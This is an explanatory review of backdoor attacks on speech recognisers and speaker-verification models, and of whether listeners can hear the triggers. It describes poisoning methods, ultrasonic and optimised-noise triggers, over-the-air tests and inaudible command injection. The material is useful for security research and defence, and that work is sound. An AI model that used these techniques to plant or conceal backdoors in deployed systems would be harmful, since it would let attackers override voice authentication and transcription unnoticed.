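# Imperceptible audio backdoor triggers: what listeners can hear and how attacks try to avoid it

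## What is an audio backdoor trigger, and who might hear it?

An audio backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a speech model during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary recordings, but when a recording contains a particular signal or alteration, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose. A trigger can be a sound laid over the speech, such as a tone or a dog's bark, or a change to the speech itself, such as a higher pitch or another person's voice. Much of the early work on backdoors dealt with images, including a well-known case in which a sticker on a stop sign makes a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Speech models are open to the same kind of attack because few developers record all their own training data. Instead, developers download public datasets, start from models that others have trained, or hire a service to do the training.

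An attacker using an audio trigger has to consider everyone who might hear it, including people who check the training recordings, people in the room when the trigger plays, and people who replay the recording afterwards. A trigger that one of these listeners misses may be obvious to another.

### How a few recordings plant a backdoor

A keyword recogniser is a small model that picks out single spoken words, like the one that detects a phone's wake phrase. Many audio backdoor experiments attack such models, and many use the *Speech Commands* dataset (Warden, 2018), which contains 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Each clip is a second long or less.

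Suppose an attacker takes some clips of other words ("right", "stop", "yes"), adds the same short tone to each, and labels them "left". A developer downloads the dataset and trains a speech recogniser on it. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The altered clips contain many different words but share one tone, so the tone is the only cue that reliably predicts their label, and the model learns to associate it with "left". The trained model still recognises "stop" when someone says it normally, but outputs "left" if the tone plays at the same time.

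An attacker can succeed by altering very few training clips. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023), Cai, Zhang and colleagues altered 1% of the training clips in a ten-word version of the dataset, with "left" as the target. They tried six kinds of trigger on four kinds of neural network, and the networks classified between 87% and almost 100% of triggered clips as "left".

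Three measures describe such an experiment. The first is the poisoning rate, the share of training recordings that the attacker has altered:

Poisoning rate = altered training recordings ÷ all training recordings

For the other two the researcher tests the finished model, once on clean recordings and once on recordings with the trigger:

Benign accuracy = clean test recordings that the model labels correctly ÷ all clean test recordings

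Attack success rate = triggered recordings from other classes that the model assigns to the target ÷ all triggered recordings from other classes

*GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses f for the model, T for the operation that adds the trigger, and y_t for the target label. Benign accuracy is the share of clean test pairs (x, y) for which f(x) = y. Attack success rate is the share of recordings x with a true label other than y_t for which f(T(x)) = y_t.

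It matters that the clips come "from other classes" because one that really says "left" should be classified as "left" with or without a backdoor. Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) included such clips in *Can You Hear It?*, where they computed both measures on the entire test set. With ten equally common words, a trigger that did nothing would score close to 10%, while one that worked on 90% of clips from other classes would score about 91%. Including these clips therefore inflates the scores of weak triggers much more than those of strong ones.

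Neither measure is enough on its own to judge an attack. A model that answered "left" to everything would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its owner would quickly discard it. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists normal performance on clean input, effectiveness with few altered samples, and stealth as the marks of a good attack.

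The attack on "left" is a poisoned-label attack, in which the altered clips have labels that don't match the spoken word. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only clips that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Clean-label attacks are harder because the model can learn to classify a clip of "left" with a tone over it from the word alone, which makes it less likely to rely on the tone. *Going in Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) compared the two types of attack using triggers made with electric-guitar effects. With correct labels, only two of the six effects worked. With false labels, altering 0.1% of the training data pushed the attack success rate above 50% in several cases.

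### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) lets the attacker alter some of the training data but nothing else. The victim chooses the network, trains it and deploys it, and the attacker can't see or influence any of these steps. Crowdsourced datasets make this plausible because anyone can contribute to them. *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes a more limited attacker, who can access only recordings of the target class and leaves the labels unchanged. To make up for the missing knowledge, this attacker designs the trigger on a stand-in model with data gathered elsewhere.

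After planting the backdoor, the attacker must get the trigger into the input when the system is in use, either by editing the audio digitally before it reaches the model or by playing the trigger through a loudspeaker near the victim's microphone. People in the room can overhear the trigger only in the second case, which is called an over-the-air attack.

Some recent work gives the attacker more power over the model. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026), the attacker downloads a public foundation model, plants a backdoor in it and publishes it again. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to their own tasks. The attacker cannot know what the task will be, so the trigger has no target label and instead makes the adapted model perform badly.

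Besides keyword spotting, backdoor attacks target speaker identification and speaker verification. Speaker identification determines which of a set of known speakers is talking. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) uses clicking sounds as triggers and trains one poisoned model to link each of several clicks to a different speaker. Speaker verification checks whether a voice matches the identity the speaker claims, as when a bank checks a caller. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that a backdoor in such a system can override the identity check without alerting anyone.

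Unlike the other tasks, transcription produces text rather than one label from a list. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) uses everyday environmental sounds as triggers against Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. *GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026) targets single words by laying about 400 milliseconds of faint noise over one spoken word in a training clip and changing only that word in the transcript. A poisoned model can then write "allowed" where the speaker said "denied". The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on average across two languages and four transcription models.

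### Sound as a model receives it

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of the sound wave at one instant. The sampling rate is the number of these values per second. A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, a bound called the Nyquist limit. The Speech Commands clips have a sampling rate of 16,000 values per second (16 kHz), so they contain nothing above 8 kHz. To use a 21 kHz trigger tone, Koffas and colleagues first had to convert the clips to 44.1 kHz.

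Most speech models use a processed form of this list. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and calculates how much of each frequency every window contains, using the short-time Fourier transform. If each window lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, a one-second clip gives nearly a hundred windows. For each frequency in each window, the transform gives a magnitude, which is the strength of that component, and a phase, which is the component's position in its cycle. Two components with the same frequency and strength can peak at slightly different moments if their phases differ.

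A spectrogram shows the magnitude of each frequency over time and normally leaves out phase. Mel features reduce this further by pooling neighbouring frequencies into a few dozen bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches how people tell pitches apart. A log-mel spectrogram records the logarithm of the energy in each band, and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, also commonly used, are a compact summary of the same bands. A model can learn a trigger only if the trigger changes whichever of these features the model receives. A few models, such as the speaker recogniser RawNet3, which Xiong and colleagues tested, take the raw waveform as input instead.

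An attacker can build a trigger in two broad ways, by adding a sound to a recording or by transforming the recording itself. In *Going in Style*, Koffas and colleagues write the first as x + t, where x is the recording and t is the same sound every time. They write the second as S(x), where S is the same operation every time but the result depends on the speech. A beep is an added trigger, and a pitch shift is a transformation. Only an added trigger puts a separate sound into the recording that somebody could pick out and describe.

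### Sound as a person hears it

The hearing threshold is the quietest level at which a person can detect a tone in silence. It depends strongly on frequency, and near the top of the hearing range it rises so steeply that adults hear practically nothing above 20 kHz. A 21 kHz tone can therefore play at some strength without anyone in the room noticing.

A sound well above the threshold of hearing in silence may still go unheard during speech, because a louder sound can hide a weaker one close to it in frequency or time. This effect is called masking. Cai and colleagues use it in one of their triggers. They raise the pitch of the whole clip, then insert a short high-pitched signal at its most energetic stretch, where the voice is loudest.

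Transformations add no sound that could be masked, so whether listeners can hear them depends on the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in a property such as pitch, loudness or duration that listeners detect reliably under stated conditions. The same attack shifts pitch by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.33. This is far more than a just-noticeable difference, and anyone who heard the clip before and after would know that something had changed.

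Engineers often use a signal-to-noise ratio instead of these hearing measures. It compares the power of the speech with the power of the trigger, in decibels. Nafez and colleagues require at least 22 decibels in the altered stretch, so the speech there has at least 158 times the power of the added noise. The ratio is easy to calculate and measures how much energy the attacker added, but whether a person hears that energy depends on where it falls. The same amount can be inaudible under a loud vowel or audible as a thin whistle at a frequency where the voice is weak.

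### Who could notice, and when

People may first hear a trigger before training, when they check the dataset. For Speech Commands, Warden described using software to remove clips that were too short or too quiet, then paying workers to listen to the rest and type the word they heard. One worker judged each clip, and clips were removed if the answer didn't match the label. This check would reject a clip of "right" labeled "left" even if the trigger were inaudible, because the word is wrong. A clean-label clip, whose label matches the spoken word, would pass, and may do so even with a plainly audible beep, because workers weren't asked whether the clip sounded odd.

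A clean-label clip must stay intelligible. Thirty participants tried to name the words in clips with and without the guitar effects used by Koffas and colleagues. They got 95% of the untouched clips right, 89% with a simple chorus effect, and 45% with a combination of pitch shift, distortion and chorus. A check like Warden's would have rejected about half of the clips with that combination, even if every label was correct.

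False labels are easier to spot in some tasks than in others. To notice that a recording is filed under the wrong speaker number, a checker has to know the voice or compare it with others in the same folder. In transcription, older attacks replace the whole transcript with one fixed sentence, and Nafez and colleagues point out that a checker can find these by counting repeated transcripts, without listening to any audio.

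A bystander who is present when the trigger is used hears it only once, in passing, and has no clean version to compare it with. The trigger can therefore be loud, as long as it is unremarkable. Yun and colleagues use this by choosing sounds such as barking dogs, sirens and musical instruments, which the attacker can play at any point while the victim speaks. How well this works must depend on the place, since a siren that is normal on a city street would draw attention in a quiet office. If the attacker edits the audio after the microphone has picked it up, the bystander doesn't hear the trigger.

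In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) use one person's natural voice as the trigger, so the model misbehaves whenever that person talks. Using two minutes of real recordings of the actress Judi Dench and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program, they made one version of Whisper output a fixed phrase instead of a transcript for 90.2% of her unseen clips. A bystander has nothing to notice, because the attack doesn't add to or alter the person's speech. However, the attacker must control the model's fine-tuning, rather than just slip clips into a dataset.

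The third occasion comes after something has gone wrong, when an investigator replays the recording. The investigator can listen through headphones as often as necessary, turn up the volume, compare the recording with others of the same speaker, and perhaps find the clean original. Most importantly, the investigator can examine a spectrogram. In the study by Cai and colleagues, ten listeners rated every clip with an ultrasonic trigger as natural, but a spectrogram plainly shows the trigger as energy at frequencies where a voice has none. However, the surviving copy may not contain the trigger. If the system archived its audio at a 16 kHz sampling rate, the 21 kHz tone that misled the model is no longer in the file.

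### Inaudible, indistinguishable, natural-sounding

Researchers tend to use the word "stealthy" for several different properties. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, for instance, calls a trigger stealthy if it is "low-volume, plausible, or perceptually hidden", and a trigger can have any of those properties without the others. It helps to distinguish three standards.

An added signal is *inaudible* if a person cannot hear it at all. The standard example is the 21 kHz tone used by Koffas and colleagues. The word has no clear meaning for a transformation, because a transformation adds no separate signal.

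A triggered recording is *indistinguishable* if listeners cannot tell it from the clean original when they hear both. The proper test is a direct comparison, such as an ABX test. A listener hears the two versions, then a third clip, X, which is a copy of one of them, and says which one it matches. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time on average. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports an ABX test of a related attack, which uses faint noise to fool a model that has no backdoor. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers compared 12 pairs of clips. Their average accuracy was not significantly above 50%, though individual scores varied considerably. The filter of Xiong and colleagues is a good candidate for an indistinguishable backdoor trigger because, in its ideal form, it shifts the phase of the speech without changing any magnitudes.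 They assessed its stealth by inspecting spectrograms and waveforms, running software that predicts quality ratings, and checking that the words stay intelligible, but it would take a comparison by ear to establish whether listeners can detect it.

A triggered recording is *natural-sounding* if it arouses no suspicion when somebody hears it alone. The clearest example is a converted voice. Cai and colleagues used software to give clips the voice of a different speaker, which served as the trigger, and their ten listeners rated all five sample clips as natural. Anyone who heard one of these clips next to the original would easily notice that the speaker was different. But Lan and colleagues observe that a change of pitch or voice is unlikely to make people suspicious if they don't know what the original sounded like.

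If an added signal is truly inaudible, listeners can't tell the recording from the original, and a recording they can't tell from the original sounds just as natural. Neither implication holds in reverse. A natural-sounding trigger is good enough to get past a bystander, and it also gets past a dataset checker if the label is right and the word is clear. An investigator who has the original will catch it, and one with a spectrogram may find even an inaudible trigger.

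Natural-sounding is also the loosest of the three, because people are suspicious even of untouched recordings. Lan and colleagues asked participants to label clips as clean or suspicious. Participants labelled clips with the paper's trigger "clean" 68% of the time and untouched clips "clean" 78.4% of the time, so more than a fifth of the verdicts on untouched clips were "suspicious".

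## Why are added tones, noises and clicks easy to notice?

The first audio backdoors used added sounds, and Koffas and colleagues describe two examples. In 2018, Liu and colleagues added background noise to speech and retrained a model to recognise the altered recordings as one chosen word. In 2021, Xu and colleagues used a random sequence of sample values, which sounds like a burst of static.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, used quieter sounds to attack speaker verification systems, which are a harder target. These systems convert each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. When a customer enrols, the system averages the embeddings of a few recordings, and it later accepts any recording whose embedding is close enough to that average. An attacker who poisons the training data can't know who will enrol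 later, so there is no label to attach a trigger to.

Zhai and colleagues sorted the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own trigger, a faint single-frequency tone. They added these tones to 15% of the recordings, at 45 dB below the loudest speech. The model learned to place each tone near the voices of its group. The attacker then tries all 20 tones in turn, hoping that one lands close enough to the enrolled customer's voice. At least one tone was accepted in 45% to 63.5% of enrolments, depending on the model and dataset.

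One tone shared by all speakers mostly failed, because training pushes the embeddings of different speakers apart while a shared tone pulls them together. It succeeded 99.5% of the time in one test, but the model's error rate on clean recordings rose from 12% to 21.1%. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* reports that the grouped version failed on a dataset of about 6,000 speakers, and that real systems are unlikely to allow a caller the many attempts this attack needs.

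Koffas and colleagues criticized all these triggers as unintelligible but audible, so people could tell a triggered recording from a clean one. They didn't test this claim with listeners, and it is least certain for the tones used by Zhai and colleagues. If the loudest speech reaches 65 dB, a tone 45 dB lower plays at 20 dB. Someone wearing headphones in a silent room might hear the tone during a pause in the speech, but the background noise of an ordinary office would probably cover it.

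### What the model and the listener both pick up

A model learns a fixed added sound easily because the sound stays the same while the words and voices around it change. A sound unlike speech is also easier to learn. The pitch of a voice drifts, but a steady tone stays at one frequency and appears on a spectrogram as a straight horizontal line. A click puts energy into many frequencies for an instant and appears as a vertical line. Lan and colleagues saw the benefit of a distinctive sound when they shortened their triggers to a tenth of a second. At that length, a plain whistle worked better than a trigger they had optimised by computer, although the optimised trigger did better at every greater length.

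The same qualities make the sound stand out to people. A beep doesn't follow the voice, so listeners hear it as a separate sound and learn to recognise it when it recurs. Lan and colleagues played 100 clips to each of 20 volunteers, and 20 of the clips contained a whistle. The volunteers called fewer than a fifth of the whistle clips clean, were unsure about nearly half and found the rest suspicious. Lan and colleagues think the repetition gave the whistle away. One whistle is an ordinary sound, but somebody checking a dataset may wonder why the same whistle keeps turning up behind the same word.

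### Longer triggers

Koffas and colleagues varied the length of their ultrasonic tone from 20 milliseconds to one second. On two convolutional networks, long tones reached a high attack success rate with only 20 poisoned samples among about 37,000 training clips. Short tones did poorly with 20 samples and much better with 80. A 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip needed about 200 poisoned samples to get close to a 100% success rate.

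Much of this is because the model receives a clip as nearly one hundred overlapping windows. A 20-millisecond tone touches only four or five of them, while a one-second tone touches them all. Splitting the 20-millisecond tone into five 4-millisecond pieces spread over the clip raises the count to about 15 windows. On the smaller network, the split tone worked much better than a single piece of the same total length.

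On that network, a short tone worked worst in the middle of the clip. Koffas and colleagues concluded that a trigger works best when it doesn't overlap with speech. This is a problem for an attacker using an audible trigger, because the pauses where the model learns the trigger most easily are also where people hear it best. Length creates a similar problem, because a long audible tone gives people more time to notice it, while an ultrasonic tone can last as long as the attacker likes.

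### Louder triggers

Zhai and colleagues found that their attack success rate rose with the volume of the tones. To compare volumes, most studies use the signal-to-noise ratio:

Signal-to-noise ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ trigger power)

Each 10 dB increase in the ratio of speech power to trigger power makes the trigger ten times weaker relative to the speech. The trigger has 10% of the speech's power at 10 dB, 1% at 20 dB and 0.1% at 30 dB.

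People may hear a tone even when it has only one per cent of the voice's power. Suppose a voice reaches the listener at 60 dB and the tone at 40 dB. The voice may mask the tone while the person is talking, but a one-second clip of a single word usually has a pause before or after the word, when only the recording's background noise can mask the tone. If that noise is at 30 dB, the tone has ten times its power. The 20 dB ratio describes the clip as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much the tone stands out during the pause.

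Lan and colleagues tested how people react to triggers made of optimised noise, rather than a pure tone, at several levels. At 20 dB, volunteers called 32% of the triggered clips clean and 62% suspicious. The share they called clean rose to 68% at 30 dB and 72% at 40 dB, still below the share for untouched clips. Most of the gain in stealth came by 30 dB, which Lan and colleagues used as their standard setting. Above that level, the attack began to weaken because the model no longer learned the trigger properly.

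Triggers with the same ratio can also differ greatly in loudness. The formula that Lan and colleagues use compares the total energy of the clip with that of the trigger, so a short trigger has to be louder than a long one to reach the same ratio. In a one-second clip at 30 dB, a half-second trigger has 0.2% of the clip's average power while it plays, and a trigger lasting a tenth of a second has 1%, as much as the tone in the example above. Longer triggers still worked better in Lan and colleagues' tests, even though they are quieter at a fixed ratio, so length itself must help.

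### Clicks as loud as the voice

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* uses much louder triggers. They are clicks from pens, keyboards and computer mice, each 220 milliseconds long and placed at a random point in the recording. At the standard level of 0 dB, a click is as loud as the average recording in the training set, so anyone comparing the recording with and without the click would hear the difference. The paper claims that the click sounds natural because people expect to hear clicks in real recordings.

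The researchers linked a click to one target speaker by adding it to 20% of the recordings from 250 other speakers and relabelling those recordings as the target's. This altered 0.85% of the training data, and the model named the target speaker in 97.49% of tests with the click. With 50 targets, each with its own click, the researchers altered 16.63% of the data and the average attack success rate was 65.98%. Accuracy on clean recordings fell slightly, from 92.17% to 91.05%. The model named the target of a different click in less than 0.4% of tests.

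An attacker can't control exactly how loud a click will be in a real recording, so the researchers also trained models with clicks at random levels between −3 and +3 dB. With one target, the attack success rate was 84.83% at −3 dB, 90.31% at 0 dB and 93.32% at +3 dB. With 50 targets, the average rates at those levels were 59.81%, 68.92% and 69.06%. The paper's headline figure of 95.04% is for the best single target out of 50.

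It isn't clear which of these clicks were louder. By the usual formula, +3 dB means a click with half the power of the speech, which matches the description of the method. In the discussion of the results, however, +3 dB is the louder setting, and the conclusion is that louder clicks work better. That would fit the other studies, but the figures support it only if the signs in the results are the reverse of those in the usual formula.

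The study measures stealth by the model's accuracy on clean recordings, which shows whether the owner would notice a faulty model but not whether a listener would find the clicks odd. Many of the recordings come from online videos with background noise, so listeners may well not find a click suspicious. A click would seem more suspicious in a quiet studio recording, especially if it were as loud as the speaker's voice.

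### Sounds that people hear and ignore

Other attackers also accept that people will hear the trigger, and try to choose a sound that listeners will ignore. In 2022, Shi and colleagues used sounds shorter than a second, such as birdsong. They optimised the trigger and the model together while moving the trigger to random positions in the recordings, so that it would work wherever it occurred. Previous attacks placed the trigger at a fixed point, which is difficult when a live speaker may start at any moment. Lan and colleagues object that Shi's attacker needs control of both the model and the whole training set. They also note that the trigger is audible and that Shi and colleagues did not test it on listeners.

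In the same year, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one in 2018) removed the need for a loudspeaker. *Evil Operation* (2023) calls their attack opportunistic because sounds in the environment can activate it. The attacker chooses a sound that is likely to occur near the victim's system, trains the backdoor to respond to it and waits. People nearby have little reason to be suspicious because the sound is normal there. Lan and colleagues point out the disadvantage that the sound may not occur for a long time.

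*Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs on four keyword recognisers. Shi's attack reached success rates of 94.80% to 96.46% with 500 to 600 poisoned samples, and Liu's reached 92.13% to 94.26% with 450 to 500. Triggers that changed the pitch or voice of the speech did better, reaching 97.13% to 99.27% with 300 to 450 samples. A constant sound is therefore not always the easiest trigger to learn. One likely reason is that a short sound affects only part of a clip, while a change of voice affects all the speech in it. The ranking deserves some caution because Huang and colleagues were comparing these attacks with their own voice-based trigger.

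### A trigger optimised to be quiet

An attacker who picks a whistle or a bird call can't be sure that the model will learn it well. When Lan and colleagues added a whistle to clips of the target word and left the labels correct, the attack succeeded 36.17% of the time on Speech Commands. Varying the whistle's position raised the success rate to 56.65%. Their own attack, FlowMur, instead searches for a sound that pushes the model towards the target word.

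The search starts with random noise, half a second long for Speech Commands, and a limit on its amplitude. The software adds the noise to a clip at a random position and measures how far the stand-in model's answer is from the target word. It then adjusts the noise slightly to bring the answer closer, trims anything that exceeds the limit, and moves on to the next clip. It goes through the whole dataset 1,000 times. For attacks over the air, it also mixes in recordings of everyday noise. In symbols, the search looks for the trigger δ that minimises the sum of

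L(f(Add(x, δ, τ) + w), y_t)

over all clips x. Here f is the stand-in model, τ is the random position, w is the everyday noise and y_t is the target word. Add places the trigger in the clip, and L measures how far the answer is from the target.

Lan and colleagues then added the finished trigger to 70% of the clips of the target word, or roughly 7% of a dataset with ten equally common words. They adjusted its volume for each clip to keep the ratio at 30 dB, because a slight noise that goes unnoticed in a noisy recording can sound harsh in a quiet one. The attack success rate was 99.83% on Speech Commands and 98.29% on a set of Persian football terms. It stayed above 80% when they altered only 10% of the target word's clips. When they altered all of them, accuracy on clean recordings dropped sharply because the model had no example of the word without the trigger.

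The attack also worked through the air, though less reliably. The researchers played triggered clips from a phone one metre from a laptop microphone. The attack succeeded with more than 80% of clips in a laboratory with 38 dB of background noise, and with more than 60% in a restaurant with 50 dB. When six people spoke commands in the laboratory while the phone played the trigger, the attack worked more than 79% of the time for each of them.

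Lan and colleagues describe their trigger as both inaudible and imperceptible, but their listening test shows only how natural the clips sound. The results also apply only to the trigger levels the volunteers heard, 20 to 40 dB below the speech. In the test with live speakers, the standard volume was 55 dB for both the voice and the trigger, so a bystander would have heard a trigger about as loud as conversation. The listening test did not cover that case.

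### Sirens and barking dogs

Yun and colleagues use the sound of a siren, a barking dog, a flute or an oboe as a trigger that has to disrupt any task built on a foundation model. During training, they mix the sound into speech at random points and teach one of the model's middle layers to produce the same output whenever the sound is present, whatever the person is saying. The later layers then receive little information about the speech. A second part of the training keeps the model useful on clean recordings.

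A siren 10 dB below the speech raised the transcription model's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, from 11.4% to 98.4%. The other three sounds raised it to between 96.0% and 99.7%. The siren also cut accuracy in speaker identification from 76.9% to 0.7%. When the siren was 20 dB below the speech in both training and use, the error rate was still 93.4%. The attack was less effective when the levels in training and use differed by 10 dB, with an error rate of 88.2% in one direction and 53.7% in the other. An attacker therefore needs some idea of how loud the trigger will be when the microphone picks it up.

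In the over-the-air test, the researchers placed two loudspeakers on opposite sides of a microphone, each one metre away. One played speech and the other played a one-second trigger of comparable loudness. The backdoored model's error rate was 82.74% in this setup and 80.71% when a single loudspeaker played both sounds.

Yun and colleagues call their triggers inconspicuous, meaning that people would consider them ordinary. As evidence, they report that the siren barely affects a clean model (one without a backdoor), raising its error rate from 11.4% to 14.4%. This suggests that the siren doesn't drown out the speech, but it doesn't measure what a person in the room would think of the sound. The siren had a larger effect over the air, where it raised the clean model's error rate from 15.3% to about 25%, so it did interfere with the speech at the volume used in the room.

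A common sound can also set off the backdoor by accident. Liu and colleagues wanted this in 2022, but for most attackers it risks exposing the attack, since a user may notice that the system fails whenever a siren passes. Yun and colleagues tried to prevent accidental activation with a trigger made of a beep followed by a bark. The two sounds in that order raised the error rate to 81.9%, compared with 14.9% for a bark alone, 11.9% for a beep alone, and 12.5% for the reverse order. This gives the attacker more control over when the backdoor activates, but a beep followed by a bark sounds stranger than either sound alone.

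Background noise can also hide a trigger. In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) add frequencies weaker than the noise around the speaker. Against systems that recognize wake words and speakers, their attack succeeded more than 98.2% of the time with digital audio and 81.0% over the air. They call the trigger inaudible because it is more than 3.54 dB below the background noise, or less than half the noise's power. But a listener may still hear the trigger if it concentrates its power in a few narrow bands while the noise spreads over the whole frequency range.

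## Can a trigger be hidden where people cannot hear it?

An attacker who uses an audible trigger has to make it faint or unremarkable. A trigger above about 20 kHz doesn't need to be either, because adults hear practically nothing at those frequencies. Koffas and colleagues tested a 21 kHz tone in 2021, and at the time they knew of no earlier study of inaudible backdoor triggers in speech recognition.

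### A tone above the range of hearing

Koffas and colleagues used a sine wave, which contains a single frequency, as the trigger. They converted two versions of the Speech Commands dataset to 44.1 kHz. The first had 21,312 clips of ten words, and the second had 58,252 clips of 30 words. They gave every poisoned clip the target label, which was "off" for the first version and "on" for the second.

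They attacked two convolutional networks, with about 285,000 and 6 million adjustable values, and an LSTM with an attention layer. An LSTM reads a clip in order, and the attention layer learns which moments matter most. With long tones, 80 poisoned samples were enough for the attack to succeed close to 100% of the time on the convolutional networks. That is 0.59% of the training clips in the ten-word version and 0.21% in the 30-word version. Accuracy on clean recordings hardly changed for the smaller convolutional network. For the larger one, it fell from 95.14% to 93.52% on 30 words, although that network's results varied by more than this difference.

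The LSTM was harder to attack. Even with 200 poisoned samples, its attention layer didn't pick out a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the clip. Splitting a tone into five pieces, which touch more of the overlapping windows, clearly helped the attack on this network and on the smaller convolutional one. On the larger convolutional network, the attack needed splitting only with the shortest tone.

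The conversion to 44.1 kHz probably made the trigger easier to learn. It added more values per second but no sound above 8 kHz, so the tone fell in a part of the spectrum that was empty in every clean clip. Speech recorded at 44.1 kHz has hiss from "s" sounds and microphone noise above 8 kHz, which would make the difference between clean and triggered clips smaller. Koffas and colleagues did not train a model on such recordings.

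### The phone test

To test whether ordinary equipment can play and pick up a 21 kHz tone, the researchers played it on a laptop. They heard nothing, but a phone app showed the signal. They then installed the smaller convolutional network in an Android app that recognises ten words, using their strongest settings of 80 poisoned samples and a one-second trigger. They played the tone from the laptop or from cheap home cinema speakers, with the phone beside the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away. They repeated each test 15 times, both in silence and while somebody said the nine non-target words.

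The trigger worked only in silence. When played from the laptop, it had a high success rate only if the phone was right beside the laptop. When played from the home cinema speakers, it succeeded more than 80% of the time at up to one metre, and Koffas and colleagues report that it still worked at 1.5 metres, though less often. The tone was weaker than a normal voice at every position, and they attribute the failure during speech to this. The attack did better when the user spoke quietly or held the phone further from the mouth.

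This result is weaker than the digital one. In silence there is no spoken command to change, so the attacker made the phone report a word that nobody had said. At a normal speaking volume, the attack failed to turn one spoken word into another, which is the usual aim of a backdoor. Koffas and colleagues suggest that stronger equipment would improve the attack, but they did not test any.

Lan and colleagues raise another objection, that the tone has to be at a fixed position in the recording. This matters for short pulses, but much less for a one-second tone, which fills a one-second clip. An attacker could also leave the tone playing all day without anyone nearby noticing.

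### Why most speech systems would lose the tone

Because of the Nyquist limit, a 21 kHz tone needs a sampling rate above 42 kHz. The 44.1 kHz that Koffas and colleagues used is just high enough, but speech systems usually work at 16 kHz and keep nothing above 8 kHz. If a device sampled the tone at 16 kHz without filtering it, the tone would be recorded as a 5 kHz tone (21 − 16 = 5), which people can hear. To prevent such false tones, audio equipment and conversion software filter out the high frequencies first. A developer who converts a poisoned dataset to 16 kHz therefore removes the trigger, even without knowing it is there.

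Koffas and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that with a lower sampling rate, the attacker would have to modify the whole training dataset, which requires far more access than their threat model allows. They also point out that public speech-to-text services accept higher rates and that other tasks, such as recognising musical genres, need them.

Even a system that records at 44.1 kHz can remove the tone with a low-pass filter, which blocks everything above a chosen frequency. Koffas and colleagues note that filtering in software takes computing time and that a hardware filter would be unwelcome on a device that also analyses music. The phone in the test did record the tone, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they argue that ultrasonic pulses can't be used in physical attacks at all because they can't pass such filters. Their argument does hold for any system with a filter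 set below 21 kHz.

### The click at the start

Koffas and colleagues could hear a slight click at the beginning of samples poisoned with the tone when they played them at high volume. They still considered the trigger "practically inaudible" because the click was much quieter than the speech and hard to hear unless the listener expected it.

An abrupt start can produce a click like this. Only a sine wave that goes on forever has exactly one frequency. If a tone of frequency f₀ switches on at full strength and off again after T seconds, its strength at another frequency f is roughly proportional to

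|sin(π(f − f₀)T)| ÷ (π|f − f₀|)

The peak, at f₀, has the value T, which is 0.02 for a 20-millisecond tone. At 5 kHz, which is 16 kHz away, the formula gives at most 1 ÷ (π × 16,000), or about 0.00002. That is a thousandth of the peak, or 60 dB lower. This stray energy is concentrated when the tone switches on and off, so a listener would hear it as a click rather than a hum.

Turning up the volume makes both the tone and the click louder. This is a problem for the attacker, who needs a tone strong enough for the microphone to pick up over somebody's voice. Fading the tone in and out over a few milliseconds would remove most of the stray energy. Splitting the trigger into five pieces would add more, because it creates ten abrupt edges instead of two. The formula also predicts a click at the end of the tone, but Koffas and colleagues heard one only at the start, so the playback equipment may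 have contributed.

The researchers did not test the trigger on other listeners. They based the claim that it is inaudible on their own listening and on the known limits of hearing, which are good evidence that people cannot hear the tone itself. In a later study by Cai and colleagues, ten people rated ultrasonic clips as natural, but nobody asked them to detect a tone or a click.

### Using the microphone's imperfections

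The sampling limit applies to what the device converts into numbers, and sound can change before it gets that far. Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury (2017), in *BackDoor*, which despite its title is not about backdoored models, showed that unmodified microphones can pick up sounds at around 40 kHz. An ideal microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the incoming sound. In a real one, the diaphragm and amplifier add small extra terms:

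V_out = a₁V_in + a₂V_in² + a₃V_in³ + …

Roy and colleagues show that when the input consists of two tones, f₁ and f₂, the squared term adds components at 2f₁, 2f₂, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Tones at 40 and 45 kHz, for example, produce components at 80, 90, 85 and 5 kHz. The microphone's filter removes the first three and passes the 5 kHz component. Because this component arises before the filter, a system that samples at 16 kHz keeps it. A person beside the device hears nothing, because the 5 kHz component exists only inside the device.

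An attacker can send speech the same way. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, 2017) varied the strength of an ultrasonic carrier in step with a recorded voice v. The signal has the form (1 + v) × cos(2πf_c t), where f_c is the carrier frequency. Squaring it leaves a low-frequency part equal to ½ + v + ½v², which contains the voice plus some distortion. Inaudible commands sent this way made an iPhone start a FaceTime call and switched an Android phone to airplane mode. The phones' voice assistants had no backdoor and were only obeying the commands they received.

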